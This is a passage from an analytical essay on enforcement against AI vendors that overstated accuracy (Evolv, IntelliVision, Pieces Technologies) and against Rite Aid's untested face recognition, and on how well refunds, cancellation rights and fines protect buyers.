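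The best figures on the resulting workload come from Dorchester County, Maryland. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that over seven months the county's scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. Roughly 23 percent of scans produced an alert, and 99.6 percent of alerts were not confirmed weapons. "False alarm rate" could mean either figure. Even at one minute per alert, staff would have needed about 560 hours.

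The county's experience does not show whether the scanners were worth having, since 123 weapons is a serious number. But a school that budgeted for a 70 percent saving in labor could easily have had too few people to search the bags.

It is not clear that any school did so. Granite School District in Utah paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and another $250,000 a year for security staff to run the scanners, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over four years, staff would cost more than three times as much as the equipment. The district did not expect the scanners to run without staff, though Evolv's claim may still have led it to hire fewer people than it would have for metal detectors.

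### How schools used the right to cancel

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, testing or labor costs. It also gave schools that bought scanners between April 2022 and June 2023 a 60-day window to cancel their contracts. Schools did not qualify if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed extra ones more than 45 days after the first.

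Schools that ran a pilot or later bought more scanners had evidence besides the advertising, so excluding them makes some sense. But a pilot mainly reveals false alarms. It won't show how many weapons the scanners miss unless the school sends people through with test weapons. And a large district could have ordered 15 scanners based on the advertising alone.

Evolv (2025) reported that only 5 of the 65 customers eligible to cancel did so, while 4 others bought more scanners. The five that cancelled had 24 of the 237 scanners covered by the offer, and all five asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year.

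Schools may have stayed with Evolv because they were satisfied. Lawrence Fernandez, the safety director of a district in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that the FTC's findings did not "mean anything to us" because his staff used the scanners every day. He had also tested them by having law enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable". Schools in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, also run regular accuracy tests. Both districts seem to have had better evidence than Evolv's advertising. An investment fund affiliated with Cera and Koppelman's publisher held Evolv shares, so the publisher had a financial interest in good news about the company.

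A school's satisfaction with its scanners is weaker evidence that they work if the school has never tested them. Staff see the weapons that the scanners detect, but they don't learn about a missed weapon unless someone uses it. Several officials pointed to a fall in the number of weapons found, which could mean that students stopped bringing weapons or that they learned which ones the scanners miss.

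Evolv's notice gave schools little reason to reassess the scanners. Evolv told them that the FTC considered some of the company's marketing misleading, without identifying the claims or giving a detection rate. A school kept its contract by default, and cancelling meant finding a replacement and explaining to parents why the scanners were gone.

A sheriff's office in Tennessee gave the clearest sign of a change in behavior when it promised to evaluate other technologies before spending more on Evolv's. Baltimore's schools, by contrast, had signed a $5.46 million contract while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. The district in Utica, New York, cancelled its contract in 2022, two years before the settlement, as NBC Chicago reports. Evolv's revenue grew by 40 percent in 2025, according to Quartr's *Evolv Technologies (EVLV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026),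 so the case did not do lasting damage to its sales.

Researchers could use the order's cut-off date to test whether schools that didn't cancel began checking more carefully, which a count of cancellations can't show. Schools that bought scanners just before the end of June 2023 could receive the notice, while otherwise similar schools that bought just afterwards could not. If the first group later ran more tests or hired more staff than the second group, the notice probably had some effect.

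### Why schools got no refunds

Schools that cancelled owed nothing for the remaining years, but they did not get back what they had already paid. A school that signed a four-year contract in August 2022 and left in June 2025 would have paid for nearly three of the four years.

The FTC's power to recover money is limited. It sued Evolv under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this section does not allow the agency to seek money for past violations. Another section allows refunds, but for ordinary deception the FTC must first complete an administrative case and then prove to a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

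Even the schools' right to cancel their contracts was disputed. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the case but argued that this right amounted to rewriting the contracts, which Section 13(b) does not permit. Ferguson thought the remedy was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing the contracts in future. Evolv agreed to the terms, so no court had to rule on the dispute. A vendor that refused to settle might well persuade a judge that Holyoak was right.

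### A ranking that buyers could look up

IntelliVision sold its software to manufacturers and other companies that build security products. It told them that its face recognition was among the most accurate on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and had been trained on millions of faces.

IntelliVision had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests face recognition and publishes the results. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, its algorithms were not among the best 100 in December 2023, measured by how often they failed to match two pictures of the same person. Their error rates also varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then created variants of those images.

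Any business customer could have checked the ranking for free. The FTC did not report whether any did, or whether customers tested the software themselves before building it into a product. If they relied on the sales presentation instead, they did so even though NIST's results were public, perhaps because they cared more about price or did not know the results existed.

The home security system 2GIG Edge used IntelliVision's software to recognise its owners. Someone who bought that system might never have heard of IntelliVision, so if IntelliVision's direct customers didn't check its claims, that could affect people who had no chance to check them.

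In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order that requires IntelliVision to have competent testing to support any future claim about its software's accuracy or lack of bias. The agency's summary lists no refunds for the companies that had bought the software and no requirement to notify them. The claims had been on IntelliVision's website since late 2018, so some buyers could have relied on them for six years.

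### One severe error in 100,000

Texas brought a similar case under its own consumer protection law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its error rate was correct.

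Such a low rate is very hard to verify. By the earlier sample-size rule, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. That was enough for such a test, but the result would depend on which errors counted as severe and how reviewers found them.

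At least four large Texas hospitals used the product. The advertised error rate gave them a reason to check its output less, and so did Pieces' promise of its own "board-certified clinician oversight", which Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements* describes. Pieces also told hospitals that the tool would write notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Accounts of the settlement don't show how much review the hospitals did, or whether they reduced it after hearing these claims.

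Pieces agreed to explain in its advertising what its metrics mean, or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. HIPAA Journal reports that the agreement lasts five years, though the state may end it after one year if the company asks. Texas could have sought up to $10,000 per violation, but the company paid nothing.

The agreement is more useful to future buyers than Workado's email was. A hospital that knows what counts as a severe error can apply the same definition to a sample of its own notes. Such a sample could not confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, but finding two severe errors in 400 notes would give the hospital good reason to doubt the claim.

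### When the buyer never asked

The FTC has also acted against a buyer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which for years used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The system produced thousands of false matches. Employees responded by searching customers, ordering them to leave or calling the police, according to CBS News.

Rite Aid's vendors expressly declined to guarantee the system's accuracy, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's account of the complaint. The FTC says Rite Aid still did not ask whether the vendors had tested the technology, or test it itself. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mainly white ones.

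Rite Aid is therefore a clear case of weak oversight without an overstated claim. Shoppers bore most of the harm from a false match, while the company stood to gain from catching thieves. Rite Aid ignored an explicit warning, so an honest accuracy figure might have made no difference either.

The FTC relied on the other half of Section 5, which bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Shoppers could not avoid a false match because most did not know the system existed. The settlement, announced in December 2023, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. A ban like this penalizes a buyer for failing to test a system, which a correction to a vendor's advertising cannot do.

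The FTC Act mainly covers businesses, so the FTC generally cannot use it against buyers such as a state unemployment office, a public school district or a genuine nonprofit hospital. Other laws govern those buyers, and the FTC could not have acted on many of the failures in public benefits even if it had known about them.

### Later cases and other countries

Many of the FTC's AI cases, including its settlements with Growth Cave and Air AI, are mainly about promised earnings rather than accuracy. Air AI sold small businesses an AI system for phone calls and the chance to profit from reselling it. Such claims can ruin a small buyer, but they do not affect how many people an agency assigns to review a fraud detector. The settlement with Cox Media Group is more relevant because it concerns what a product could do. The company marketed an "Active Listening" service to advertisers that supposedly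 used AI to target people based on conversations near their phones. But an advertiser who believed that claim would have been wrong about whether the technology worked at all, rather than how often it failed.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write customer reviews. This was a retreat from one kind of AI enforcement, but the case was about helping users deceive others, not about an accuracy figure. The agency had approved the final Workado order four months earlier.

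In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, aimed mainly at companies that secretly steer their models' answers for ideological reasons. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal distinguishes this from hallucinations, which do not by themselves raise concerns under Section 5. A vendor would therefore not break the law merely because its system makes mistakes, but it still could by advertising a false error rate. Sayyed (2026) reads the proposal as reaffirming that principle and cites the Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado cases in support.

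Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains that the proposal also recommends prominent disclosures that users will notice, instead of warnings buried in the terms of service. If the FTC applied the same standard to error rates, vendors could not rely on a disclaimer that only the buyer's lawyers see. The FTC (2026) invited comments until July 31 and argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, citing Colorado's AI act, which the state had already replaced in May.

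Other countries have laws that could cover a false accuracy claim, though some protect organisations less than individuals. Since April 2025 Britain's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, but misleading advertising to businesses falls under separate, older regulations. The European Union also has separate directives for consumers and for misleading advertising to traders. Australia's ban on misleading conduct protects businesses too, so an Australian company could sue for losses caused by a false claim about error rates without waiting for a regulator.

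Recent cases abroad have been about matters other than false reliability claims. Australia's regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it told subscribers about a price rise that came with its AI assistant. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. Such general warnings had weak and mixed effects in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

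### What the remedies give buyers

None of the four vendors accused of false accuracy claims had to pay a fine or refund in its settlement, and none admitted wrongdoing.

| Vendor | Claim | Evidence against it | What buyers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | 98 percent accurate | 74.5 percent at best on non-academic text | Email to subscribers without a corrected figure |
| Evolv | Finds all weapons with 70 percent less labor cost | Missed knife, false alarm rate of up to 50 percent | Notice and right to cancel for 65 customers |
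| IntelliVision | Among the most accurate, no bias | Outside the top 100 in government tests | Only better-supported claims in future |
| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 | State found the figure "likely inaccurate" | Explained metrics or an outside audit |

A ban on unsupported claims mostly helps future buyers. An agency that has already planned its review team around a false figure will not learn anything from the vendor's next advertisement. A notice can reach that agency, and even a vague one should prompt a test. In the running example, even slight doubt about the vendor's figure justified an $8,000 audit, and learning that the vendor had no proof should easily raise that much doubt. A better notice would give the best available error rate, explain how to check a random sample, and go to the people who set the review budget as well as the office that signed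 the contract.

A right to cancel gives bargaining power even to a buyer that wants to keep the system. A school with 60 days to decide could threaten to cancel unless Evolv lowered its price or agreed to a test with concealed weapons. The order did not include this suggestion, and a small district might not think of it. Regulators could combine cancellation with testing by making the vendor pay for an independent test and starting the cancellation period only when the buyer has the results.

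Financial penalties would do more to deter vendors. If a false accuracy figure earns a vendor an extra $1 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, a penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make the claim unprofitable on average. If Texas had fined Pieces the maximum of $10,000 per violation and counted one violation for each of the four hospitals, the total would have been only $40,000, though a court might count violations differently. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid only $193,000 in its settlement with the FTC.

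A vendor that breaks an FTC order faces larger penalties. The FTC put the maximum at $51,744 per violation when it announced the IntelliVision settlement. That gives a company already under an order a reason to be careful, but a vendor that has never faced the FTC can still expect its first settlement for an ordinary false claim to bring little more than legal fees and bad publicity.

Buyers lose more the longer enforcement takes. Schools that bought Evolv's scanners in April 2022 waited more than two and a half years for the settlement. The FTC announced its case against Workado ten months after the company had stopped making its claim. In the running example, relying on the false figure costs the agency $2 million a year compared with full review, so the agency would lose $4 million during a two-year investigation, and a notice could not recover that money.

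### Trust in the claims that remain

Successful enforcement could also make buyers check less. In the earlier example where every vendor claimed an error rate of 2 percent, agencies reviewed every case if half the vendors were exaggerating, but none if only a quarter were. Enforcement that removed enough false claims could therefore move agencies from full review to no review. As with a real improvement in a system's error rate from 6 to 4 percent, the average cost would fall, but more than three times as many errors would reach the public. The evidence from the four cases does not show whether buyers react this way. With so few cases, buyers have little reason to think a regulator has checked the claims they still see.

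Vendors may also respond by replacing figures with slogans. After critical reports by IPVM, a security research group, Evolv's marketing changed from promising to "end the active shooter and terrorist threat" to "creating safer experiences", according to Cera and Koppelman. The new phrase is harder to challenge, but a school can't use it to work out how many guards it needs. Buyers who see no figure may still assume that the system is good, as participants did in Bhattacharya and colleagues' game-show experiment. A regulator that punishes only unsupported numbers could therefore leave buyers with fewer numbers without making them more cautious. Texas's agreement with Pieces avoids part of this problem, because the company may keep advertising an error rate if it explains how it measured that rate.
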